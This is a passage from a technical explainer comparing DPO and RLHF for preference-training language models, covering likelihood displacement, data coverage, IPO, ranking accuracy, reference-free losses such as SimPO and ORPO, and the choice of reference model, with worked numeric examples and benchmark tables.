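In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1. If annotators compare only A and C, the optimal policy, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), minimises the DPO loss, but so does (0.018, 0.929, 0.053), which divides the probabilities of A and C by ten and gives the rest to B. That policy scores 0.11 on the KL-regularised objective, while the untrained reference model scores 0.70. The DPO loss doesn't rule this policy out because it has no separate KL term and uses the reference model's probabilities only for responses in the data.

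The training process determines which of these equally good solutions the model reaches. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two models can improve the same preference objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO training often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good responses, but it can also shift to responses with the opposite meaning.

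The effect appeared even with one training prompt and one-token answers. Training the language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. In Llama 3 8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability moved to "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. It computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and scores each token by taking the inner product of that state with the token's own fixed-length vector. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may raise another token's score more than the chosen token's.

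This can happen in a made-up case with two coordinates, negation and emphasis, where "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −1). A unit step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −0.2, "Never" by −1.24 and "Yes" by +0.2. The loss falls because the gap between "No" and "Never" grows, but the score of "Yes" also rises relative to "No".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden states, minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict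 the effect.

In the most serious result, DPO training meant to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model had written the responses in the preference pairs itself, and for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and some of the lost probability went to compliance. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding an ordinary supervised loss did.

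These models date from 2024, but papers from 2026 still report the problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities in a pair towards zero, and seeks replacements for the KL divergence that resist this tendency. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) calls displacement a critical issue.

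A drop in the chosen response's probability can be desirable, because a good model should write neither response in a pair if both are mediocre. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 possible responses that shared 16 features and trained on comparisons among the first 50. The shared features allowed both DPO and reinforcement learning to raise the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while lowering the average probability of the chosen responses. In a second simulation, where responses shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses without any information about their quality.

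### How much must the data cover?

Song and colleagues also ask what coverage each method needs, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those that a trained model might write. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model. Global coverage requires a constant C such that

π(y|x)/πref(y|x) ≤ C for every policy π, prompt x and response y.

The reference model must therefore give every response a probability of at least 1/C.

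Without global coverage, DPO can fit the data almost perfectly and still score minus infinity on the KL-regularised objective. The proof uses a reference model that can generate y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. If β = 1 and the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both 0.1 too low, both probabilities are 9.5% below their optimal values, and the missing 9.5% goes to y₃. The KL penalty is then infinite because πref(y₃|x) is zero.

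A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty is finite, but it can still be large. If πref(y₃|x) were 10^(−50), y₃ alone would add about 10.7 to the KL divergence. The constant C is also enormous. The early GPT-2 experiments used 24-token continuations, of which there are more than 10^112, and since their probabilities sum to one, C must be at least that large. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is sufficient for DPO, but their error bound is proportional to C, so we can learn little from it about a real model.

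RLHF needs less data coverage if the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′. The policy it finds must do at least as well as the reference model on the learned reward minus the KL penalty, and its average reward can exceed the reference model's by at most 2R′. Its KL divergence from the reference model is therefore at most 2R′/β, and the data only have to cover policies within that distance. Developers often clip or normalise reward scores, which keeps them bounded, but DPO does not bound the implicit reward of an unseen response.

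Gopalan and colleagues object that global coverage is not sufficient, because their three-response example satisfies it with C = 3 and DPO still fails. The two results are compatible because the sufficiency proof assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses, which the example's one-parameter model cannot achieve. DPO needs both coverage and a model that can express the reward.

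One remedy is to restore the missing KL penalty. Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from responses that the current model writes, which need no labels. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a summarization task, this cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written reference from 44.4% to 50.5%. PPO did better still, which suggests that the KL penalty accounts for only part of RLHF's advantage.

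Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, since each updated model then generates the responses that the next round must cover. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses this form of DPO when each batch of responses is larger than a threshold that depends on the coverage.

### Labels without noise cancel the KL penalty

Covering every response is still not enough if the labels contain no disagreement, because DPO's reward gaps then grow without limit and β loses its effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace this to the use of log-odds. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, they show, both RLHF and DPO maximise

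E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β KL(π‖πref), with Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)),

where y comes from the model and y′ from the distribution that supplied the data. Raising a preference from 50% to 73% adds 1 to Ψ, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. At 100%, Ψ is infinite and outweighs any KL penalty.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces Ψ(q) with q itself, which never exceeds 1. The loss for a preference pair becomes

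(h − 1/(2β))², where h is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses instead of an ever larger one. With a uniform reference model and two responses, one always preferred, IPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 62% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.1. DPO gives it 100% in both cases. In experiments with three responses, one label per pair and a consistent ranking, DPO converged to always giving the top response at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large.

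IPO also changes what the learned reward means. If annotators prefer one of two responses with probability p, the IPO loss is lowest when the responses' implicit rewards differ by p − 0.5. A 73% preference gives a difference of 0.23 under IPO and 1.0 under DPO, and a 99% preference gives 0.49 under IPO and 4.6 under DPO. The difference in IPO rewards therefore measures how often one response wins, and treating it as a difference in Bradley-Terry rewards would understate strong preferences.

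Ordinary DPO avoids the extreme solution mainly because developers stop training early. Hu and colleagues point out that early stopping restores the reference model's influence only by imposing the kind of constraint that breaks DPO's equivalence with RLHF. DPO may still work well, but its original derivation no longer explains why.

IPO does not solve the problem of uncompared responses. Its loss also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so multiplying both by Jiang and colleagues' factor M does not change it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's optimum is unique only if the data cover the same responses as the reference model. Razin and colleagues also observed likelihood displacement with IPO.

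### Errors that RLHF shares or adds

Some of these failures come from the data and affect both methods. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that unrestricted DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when the labels violate the Bradley-Terry model, provided a best-fitting reward with finite values exists. Circular preferences alone are therefore no reason to choose RLHF over DPO. Yang and colleagues argue that the two methods have different objectives when the RLHF optimum favours the rejected response, but the derivation of DPO does not depend on which response is favoured.

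RLHF also has to extrapolate when comparisons are missing. If annotators compare only A and C, an explicit reward model still scores B, but it bases that score on what B has in common with A and C. The KL penalty limits how far an inaccurate score can move the language model from the reference model, but the limit can be loose. If scores lie between −5 and 5 and β is 0.1, Song and colleagues' bound allows a KL divergence of up to 100. They add that even when the divergence is small, the probability of a rare response can increase greatly, so RLHF still needs good coverage close to the reference model.

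RLHF can also perform worse than DPO when its reward model is poor. In one of the original DPO paper's experiments, DPO beat PPO. Shi and colleagues attribute that result to a weak reward model, which was fine-tuned from GPT-2 Large for only three passes over the data.

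## Why can the implicit reward be right when the model prefers the worse response?

DPO trains a model to favour the chosen response more strongly than the reference model does. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the trained model can still give the rejected response the higher probability, even at the exact optimum of DPO or RLHF.

The model gap is the log-probability that the trained model gives the chosen response minus the log-probability that it gives the rejected one. The reference gap is the same difference for the reference model. A positive model gap is an absolute preference, meaning that the model is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. A model gap larger than the reference gap is only a relative preference, meaning that training has shifted the odds towards the chosen response. The DPO loss on a pair depends on the relative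 preference alone:

−log σ(β × (model gap − reference gap)).

The formula for π* gives the model gap at the exact optimum:

model gap of π* = reference gap + (r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))/β.

Suppose the reference gap is −3 and the reward difference divided by β is 1. The reference model is then about 20 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. The optimum has a gap of −2, so it is still about 7 times as likely to write the rejected response. But its implicit reward is higher for the chosen response, by the true reward difference. If β is 1, this difference correctly predicts that annotators prefer the chosen response 73% of the time.

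The KL penalty makes this outcome optimal under RLHF's objective. If these are the only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy raises the probability of the better one from 4.7% to 11.9% and scores 0.08 on the KL-regularised objective, compared with 0.05 for the reference model. A policy that made the two responses equally likely would score −0.36, because its KL penalty of 0.86 exceeds its average reward of 0.5.

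Wills and colleagues show that a low DPO loss guarantees contextual preference accuracy near the best possible value. They define this accuracy as the rate at which the model's relative preference agrees with annotators' judgements. It falls short of the best possible value by at most √(2 × excess loss), where the excess is measured from the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. With an excess of 0.005, the shortfall is therefore at most 10 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't extend to absolute preference.

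### How often do trained models prefer the chosen response?

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured absolute preference by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They consider this more important in practice than the accuracy of the implicit reward, because developers sample responses from the model itself, not from its ratio to the reference model.

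Versions of Llama 2, Gemma, Tulu 2 and Zephyr with about 7 billion parameters, all trained with RLHF or DPO, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40–42% of AlpacaFarm pairs, each with four human votes. This ranking accuracy is worse than guessing. Length explains part of it, since chosen responses are usually longer and every extra token lowers a response's probability. Adjusting for length raised accuracy to 53–54%, but it is unclear how to sample from length-adjusted probabilities. DPO barely changed the unadjusted accuracy, which went from 41.9% to 42.1% for Tulu 2 and from 41.5% to 42.1% for Zephyr.

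The result depends heavily on the pairs. On a synthetic dataset the same four models scored 75–80% without any length adjustment, and even GPT-2, which had no preference training, scored 66%.

Chen and colleagues also used the formula for the optimum to calculate what perfect training would achieve on AlpacaFarm. The median over five values of β was 93–99% for the four models, far above the measured results. These calculated figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as odds of 1,000 to 1, although four voters can easily agree by chance.

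To track rankings during training, they applied DPO to GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model misordered by the time the validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mainly because the model widened gaps that were already correct. They prove that a pair with a reference gap of −c reaches the right order only when its loss falls to −log σ(βc) or lower. Each pair's loss starts at 0.693. With β = 0.1, a pair with a reference gap of −3 must reach a loss of 0.554, while one with a gap of −47 must reach 0.009.

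Higher ranking accuracy doesn't always mean better responses. Early in the Pythia run, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, which is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's responses. Later, accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept improving, but the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer measurements are similar. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and found that the trained model preferred the chosen response in 55.9% of evaluation pairs. A better reference model helped only partly, since even the best of the three they compared, which already had preference training, had a negative gap on about 45% of the training pairs.

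### Are DPO and RLHF equivalent only when the optimum prefers the chosen response?

Yang and colleagues conclude from such cases that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives. Their theorem states that the two methods are equivalent if and only if, for every pair in the data,

reference gap > −(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))/β,

which is the condition for the optimum to have a positive model gap. When it fails, they argue, DPO can end up in an "undesirable solution space", where the model gap is above the reference gap but below zero. In the example this covers every gap between −3 and 0. The RLHF optimum of −2 lies inside it, and the paper accepts that this optimum is the correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

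In the paper's appendix, Yang and colleagues also concede that substituting π* into the Bradley-Terry model is valid whatever the sign of the gap. Their argument that the objectives differ depends instead on where DPO's loss is lowest. They observe that the loss on a pair always falls as the model gap grows, so they place DPO's optimum at infinity, while RLHF's optimum is finite and may be negative.

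This is true only if every label on the pair points the same way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose the better response with some probability p and the worse one with probability 1 − p. With z standing for β × (model gap − reference gap), the average loss is

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z).

The slope of the loss with respect to z is σ(z) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(z) = p. At that point z equals the true reward difference, which gives exactly the RLHF optimum. This holds whether the model gap is positive or negative. The table shows the loss for the example with β = 1.

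| Model gap | Loss if 73% of labels favour the better response | Loss if all labels do |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (reference model) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −2 (RLHF optimum) | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| −1 | 0.665 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 1.094 | 0.018 |

With realistic disagreement, a model that moves past −2 increases its DPO loss, and when it reaches no preference between the responses, its loss is higher than at the start. Chen and colleagues prove the same equivalence with no condition on the reference gap.

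The theorem's proof treats labels differently in its two halves. The first half, which shows that the methods agree when the condition holds, uses the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The second half is meant to show that the methods disagree when the condition fails. This half starts from the RLHF optimum, raises the gap on one offending pair and calculates that the DPO loss falls, but the calculation counts only labels that favour the chosen response. In the example, moving the gap from −2 to −1 lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.127 if only those labels are counted, but raises it from 0.582 to 0.665 if the reversed labels are included.

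The second half also never uses the failed condition. The same calculation would lower the loss on a pair with a positive reference gap, so it would show that DPO and RLHF disagree there too, contradicting the first half. Whether DPO's optimum matches RLHF's therefore depends on the labels, not on the reference gap. For the two to match, the model must still be able to express the reward, as the counterexample by Gopalan and colleagues showed, and the data must cover the relevant responses.

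Real datasets often have one label per pair, which brings back the problem of unbounded gaps, but this affects pairs whether or not they meet the paper's condition. The paper's guarantees for one variant of its method assume labels drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so they treat labels differently from the theorem.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs fail the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure is a useful count of the pairs on which the reference model favours the rejected response, but it is weak evidence about the RLHF optimum. The average reward difference divided by β was only 0.20, while the reference gaps had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the reward hardly affected the count. Taken literally, that average implies a reward difference of 0.02, meaning that annotators prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time. If the typical preference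 were 73% and the gaps roughly followed a normal distribution, about 37% of pairs would fail the condition.

### What changes when training aims for absolute preference?

Yang and colleagues are right that matching the RLHF optimum does not guarantee preferring what people preferred. A developer who wants that guarantee has to change the objective. Their constrained preference optimization (CPO) adds γ times the average model gap on the training pairs to the RLHF objective. In the resulting loss, the chosen response must win by a margin of

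γ × (1/πref(chosen|x) + 1/πref(rejected|x)).

This formula is hard to reconcile with the experiments, which used γ = 0.25. A full response can easily have a log-probability of −100, which makes its inverse probability about 10^43. No model could meet such a margin, so the code presumably rescales these probabilities.

They tested CPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct with two benchmarks in which a language model compares the tested model's responses with a baseline model's. The win rate in the first row below is adjusted for response length.

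| Benchmark | DPO | SimPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1% | 25.9% | 26.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 28.9% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On Arena-Hard, CPO's 90% confidence interval overlaps SimPO's but not DPO's. CPO's advantage over DPO was much larger when the team deliberately damaged the reference model by training it on rejected responses from 20% of the data, with CPO scoring 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 17.2%. A margin therefore seems to help when the reference model is poor. The experiments don't test the theorem, because they include no model trained with RLHF.

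Yuan and colleagues propose a smaller change, Hybrid-DPO, which replaces a negative reference gap with zero and keeps the rest of the DPO loss unchanged. (They abbreviate it to HyPO, but it is unrelated to the Hybrid Preference Optimization described earlier.) It raised the share of evaluation pairs on which Llama 3 8B preferred the chosen response from 55.9% to 60.4%. Their full recipe, which adds a better reference model and a fixed margin, beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across their AlpacaEval 2 tests with Llama 3. Without those two additions, Hybrid-DPO beat DPO by 4.7 points.

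They motivate the change with a pair whose reference gap is −3 and whose model gap has reached −1. With β = 1, DPO's gradient weight on this pair has dropped to 0.12, although the model still prefers the rejected response. They call this "premature satisfaction". Whether it is premature depends on how strongly annotators prefer the chosen response. If 73% favour it, the table above shows that −1 is already past the optimum. If 99% do, the optimum is a gap of 1.6, and DPO has slowed down too early.

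Hybrid-DPO also changes what the implicit reward means. With the same 73% preference, its loss is lowest at a model gap of about 0.6, so the model learns to favour the better response. But the implicit reward is still measured against the original reference model, and it then predicts a preference of 97%. If annotators were evenly split, it would predict an 82% preference for the response to which the reference model gives lower probability. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the method may amplify wrong labels when the reference model had ranked the responses correctly.

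Lowering β can also produce an absolute preference, and it keeps the original meaning of the implicit reward. With a reference gap of −3 and a reward difference of 1, the optimal model favours the better response once β is below one third. But lowering β weakens the penalty for all responses, so the model can also move further from the reference model where the learned reward is wrong.

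## What does a method learn when it drops the reference model?

Deleting the reference model from the DPO loss has the same effect as replacing it with a model that gives every response the same probability. The trained model's log-probabilities can still represent the annotators' rewards, but the objective no longer favours the fluent text that the original model tends to write. Other parts of training, such as a low learning rate, then have to keep the trained model's output close to that text.

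Some developers train with a reference model but drop it when they use the trained model to score responses. This shortcut differs from training without a reference model, and it distorts the reward that DPO learned.

### Three losses without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, give two reasons for removing the reference model, one of which is that it saves time and memory. In their test with Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU. They note that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if its code ran the reference model separately from training.

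Their other reason is that DPO trains the model's ratio to the reference model, but the trained model generates text without the reference. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the model gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability per token than the chosen one. A loss without a reference instead trains the model's own preference between the two responses. In the earlier example, DPO's optimum had a model gap of −2. Without the reference, the optimum is a gap of 1, so the model favours the better response.

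The table gives the loss on one pair for three such methods. Here s is the log-probability that the trained model gives a response, n is the number of tokens in the response, and p = exp(s/n) is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

| Method | Loss on one pair |
|---|---|
| Contrastive preference optimization | −log σ(β s(chosen) − β s(rejected)) − λ s(chosen) |
| SimPO | −log σ(β s(chosen)/n(chosen) − β s(rejected)/n(rejected) − γ) |
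| ORPO | −log p(chosen) − λ log σ(log-odds of chosen − log-odds of rejected), where the odds are p/(1 − p) |

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced the first of these for machine translation. Its usual abbreviation, CPO, is also used for an unrelated constrained method by Yang and colleagues. According to *InPars+* (2025), the training data combine a human translation, one from a stronger model such as GPT-4, and one from the model being trained, and the preferred translation is chosen using an automatic metric.

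*InPars+* describes the method as minimising an upper bound on the DPO loss. Such a bound exists because the DPO loss on a pair exceeds the loss without a reference by at most β times the reference gap, and only when that gap is positive. The reference gaps stay fixed during training, so lowering the loss without a reference lowers the bound on the DPO loss. But the model that minimises the bound generally doesn't minimise the DPO loss.

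ORPO combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't need a separately fine-tuned model as the reference. *ORPO* (2024) uses a ratio of odds because a ratio of probabilities would suppress rejected responses too strongly in this setting. Suppose the chosen response has an average token probability of 0.5. For the natural log of the ratio to reach 2, the rejected response's probability must fall to 0.07 if the loss compares probabilities, but only to 0.12 if it compares odds.

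### A missing reference is a uniform one

Suppose a prompt has N possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/N. The reference then cancels from the DPO loss:

β log(πθ(y₁|x)/(1/N)) − β log(πθ(y₂|x)/(1/N)) = β log πθ(y₁|x) − β log πθ(y₂|x).

The KL penalty also changes. The divergence of π from a uniform distribution is log N − H(π), where the entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y|x) over the model's own responses. Entropy is highest when all responses are equally likely. The KL-regularised objective becomes

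E[r(x,y)] + β H(π) − β log N.

The last term doesn't depend on π, so the model maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that it corresponds to the DPO loss without a reference. Its optimum is

π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Σ exp(r(x,y)/β), with the sum running over every response.

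In the three-response example, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the optimum moves from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). The average reward rises from 1.350 to 1.575, but the KL divergence from the original reference model rises from 0.323 to 0.595. On the original objective, the new policy scores 0.980 instead of 1.027.

The log-probabilities of C and A now differ by exactly 2, the true reward difference. At this optimum, β log π(y|x) can therefore serve as the reward, up to an offset for each prompt. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) adapts DPO's main theorem to show that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of this form.

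This reading doesn't hold for contrastive preference optimization, because the method includes a supervised term. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often and β and λ are both 1, the method's optimum is about (0.114, 0.307, 0.579). The log-probabilities of C and A then differ by only 1.62. *RainbowPO* (2024) points out that ORPO has a supervised term too, so its log-odds don't give the reward differences directly either.

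The example understates the effect of a uniform reference because all three of its responses are sensible. Most of GPT-2's possible 24-token responses are nonsense, and a uniform reference gives each of them as much weight as a good answer. For one good response to reach a probability of 50%, its reward would need to be about 260β higher than that of all the others. If a reference model gave the good response a probability of one in a million, about 14β would be enough.

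In practice, training without a reference model stops far from the maximum-entropy optimum. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the plain loss, with no length normalisation or supervised term, and got the best results at β = 100. At that value, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a log-probability difference of 0.01, so the exact optimum would produce nearly random tokens for any ordinary range of rewards. Yet preference training raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 7.6% to 12.8%. The model must have kept most of its original behaviour because training started from a fluent model and the loss compared only responses in the data.

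DPO reached 16.3% with its best β, and its responses were about half as long. Part of the difference came from the token that ends a response. The probability of this token separated good responses from bad ones less clearly in the model trained without a reference than in the DPO model.

### Does an entropy bonus prevent over-optimisation?

Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO's core from the maximum-entropy objective, but treat its length normalisation and margin as practical additions that don't follow from the derivation. They then test the maximum-entropy objective directly in online reinforcement learning, where the model writes new responses throughout training. This is a harder test because the model can move towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. That can lead to over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising but the responses get worse.

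Their two main training setups differed in the term added to the reward model's score:

- KL-regularised: score − β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x))
- Maximum-entropy: score − (β/n) log π(y|x)

The experiments used Pythia models of three sizes, trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o-mini compared their summaries with human-written ones. KL-regularised training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for all three sizes. The table gives the results with the entropy bonus.

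| Model | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Over-optimised | Stable, better than the starting model |
| Pythia 2.8B | Over-optimised | Over-optimised, also at 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pythia 6.9B | Over-optimised | Stable |

Even the stable runs do not show that the entropy bonus helped. At the lower learning rate, Pythia 1B did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The bonus shrank during training in stable runs and grew in over-optimised ones.

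When the model starts writing unusual text, the KL term penalises a response that has become much more likely than it was under the reference model. The entropy term doesn't use the reference model, and it gives a larger bonus to any response that is less probable under the current model. With a coefficient of 0.1, a summary with an average token log-probability of −1 gets a bonus of 0.1, and one with an average of −5 gets 0.5, whether or not it makes sense.

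To check this explanation, Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that training penalised entropy. With two of the coefficients tested, this prevented over-optimisation in Pythia 1B at the higher learning rate, but no coefficient gave stable improvement in the 2.8B model. They also limited how far each update could change the 2.8B model's probabilities, and even a very tight limit didn't prevent over-optimisation. The entropy term therefore seems to contribute to the problem, but it isn't the whole cause.

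Each configuration had only one random seed, so the odd pattern across sizes, with the middle model the least stable, could be partly chance. The experiments also cover only one task and models released in 2023. The contrast with KL-regularised training is more convincing, since the 2.8B model failed at all six entropy coefficients.

### Why can SimPO still work offline?

SimPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the model is never rewarded for producing a strange new response. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's margin also partly replaces the reference model. In the DPO loss, the model's gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses has to exceed the reference model's gap, which acts as a margin that differs from pair to pair. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair. When Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the average reference gap in each batch stayed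 within a fairly narrow range, which they take as a sign that a fixed margin can replace it.

This evidence is weak because batch averages hide the variation between pairs. The reference gaps that Yang and colleagues measured varied widely, and nearly half were negative. A negative reference gap makes a pair easier to satisfy under DPO, but SimPO's positive margin makes every pair harder to satisfy.

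The learning rate has a clearer effect. At 10⁻⁶, a rate that works for DPO, SimPO over-optimised Pythia 1B with every margin tested, and larger margins made the problem worse. SimPO did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. Meng and colleagues likewise credit a small learning rate, along with varied data and the model's robustness, for keeping a SimPO-trained model close to its starting point. They warn that without explicit regularisation, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its responses degenerate.

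With suitable settings, SimPO can do better than DPO. In Meng and colleagues' 2024 tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, it led by 3.8 to 6.4 points on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score. But when they removed SimPO's length normalisation, it fell behind DPO, so removing the reference model does not explain its advantage. SimPO's lead was much smaller in Yang and colleagues' 2026 comparison.

Such comparisons also depend on how well each method is tuned. Liu and colleagues cite a score of 14.7% for ORPO on Mistral 7B, higher than the 13.4% of an earlier DPO model trained with β = 0.1, but their own DPO model with β = 0.01 scored 16.3%.

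### Scoring with a DPO model after discarding its reference

A DPO-trained model can also serve as a reward model, but its implicit reward requires the reference model's probabilities. If these are unavailable, developers sometimes score a response by the trained model's log-probability alone. Rearranging the formula for the optimum shows what they then measure:

β log π*(y|x) = r(x,y) + β log πref(y|x) − β log Z(x).

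The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, but the middle term is higher for responses that are more likely under the reference model. In the three-response example, C's score exceeds A's by log(0.529/0.179), or 1.08, instead of the true 2. The missing 0.92 is due to the reference model giving A a higher probability than C. With β = 10, even the order is wrong, with C scoring about 7.2 below A.

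If a model is trained with the plain loss and no reference model, its log-probability is the right score, because the loss uses the log-probability as the reward. The error arises only when training and scoring use different references.

*RewardBench* (2024) measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. It tested 14 DPO-trained models as reward models, scoring responses with and without the reference model. All 14 were less accurate without it, by 4.5 to 18.0 percentage points on average. Safety accuracy fell by 10 to 49 points. Reasoning accuracy mostly stayed level or rose, probably because many of the pairs are code samples that differ in only one or two tokens, and a language model may already assign the correct version a higher probability.

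Three Qwen 1.5 chat models scored 25 to 36 points higher on ordinary chat without the reference model. Their documentation doesn't name the reference model used in training, so the benchmark's developers may have used the wrong one. When they deliberately used a similar but incorrect reference model, accuracy fell to about chance.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models detect small factual errors regardless of style. It scored four models trained with DPO on different datasets, all with Tulu 2 13B as the reference. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

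| Training data | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5% | 47.8% |

Those models are from 2024 or earlier, but the shortcut is still in use. *RMGAP*, a 2026 benchmark, states that scoring with a DPO model requires the matching reference model. When that model is unavailable, Zang and colleagues set the reference probability of every response to 1, which is the same as leaving the reference model out.

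### References that differ from the theory

DPO doesn't require the reference model to have written the responses in the data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) makes this point about image generation, where fitting the reward also uses only the labelled pairs. The source of the responses affects the optimum only when the labels, coverage or model is limited, as in the earlier examples. In some experiments, Meng and colleagues reduced the mismatch between the starting model and the data by having that model write five responses to each prompt and a separate reward model pick the best and worst.

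The reference model also doesn't have to be the model that training starts from. The derivation works for any reference that gives every response a nonzero probability, but the optimum depends on the reference. If a stronger reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the optimum in the example becomes (0.042, 0.173, 0.784). The implicit reward is correct if the developer computes it with the stronger reference. If the developer used the original reference, the difference in implicit reward between C and A would be 3.83 instead of 2.

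Liu and colleagues tried two stronger references for two models of about 7 billion parameters. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores at the best β for each combination.

| Reference model | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| The starting model itself | 16.3% | 10.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.4% | 11.2% |

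They conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model in training. Mistral 7B did best with a reference built on the same base model, and Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2, did best with Llama 3. Llama 2 and Llama 3 split text into tokens differently, but DPO can still use one as the reference for the other because it needs only the total probability of each response.

Some of the gain may come from imitating the reference model. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scores 20.6%, so the model trained with it as the reference only matched it. The best β in the two successful cases was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the starting model was the reference. A large β makes the loss pull the trained model's preferences towards those of the reference, which helps when the reference is better than the starting model. The 2026 recipe by Yuan and colleagues also uses a better reference,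 but combines it with a fixed margin.

Liu and colleagues also tested a reference that does not depend on the prompt. Their loss divided the probability of a response given the prompt by its probability without the prompt, which rewards responses that fit the prompt rather than ones that are common whatever the prompt is. Mistral 7B trained with this loss scored 13.6%, between the results for no reference and for ordinary DPO.

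Another variation updates the reference during training, which Gorbatovski and colleagues found in 2024 to improve DPO, according to Liu and colleagues. This gradually removes the original KL penalty. Suppose a developer trains to the exact optimum, makes the result the new reference and repeats the process with the same reward and β. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

πref(y|x) exp(k r(x,y)/β),

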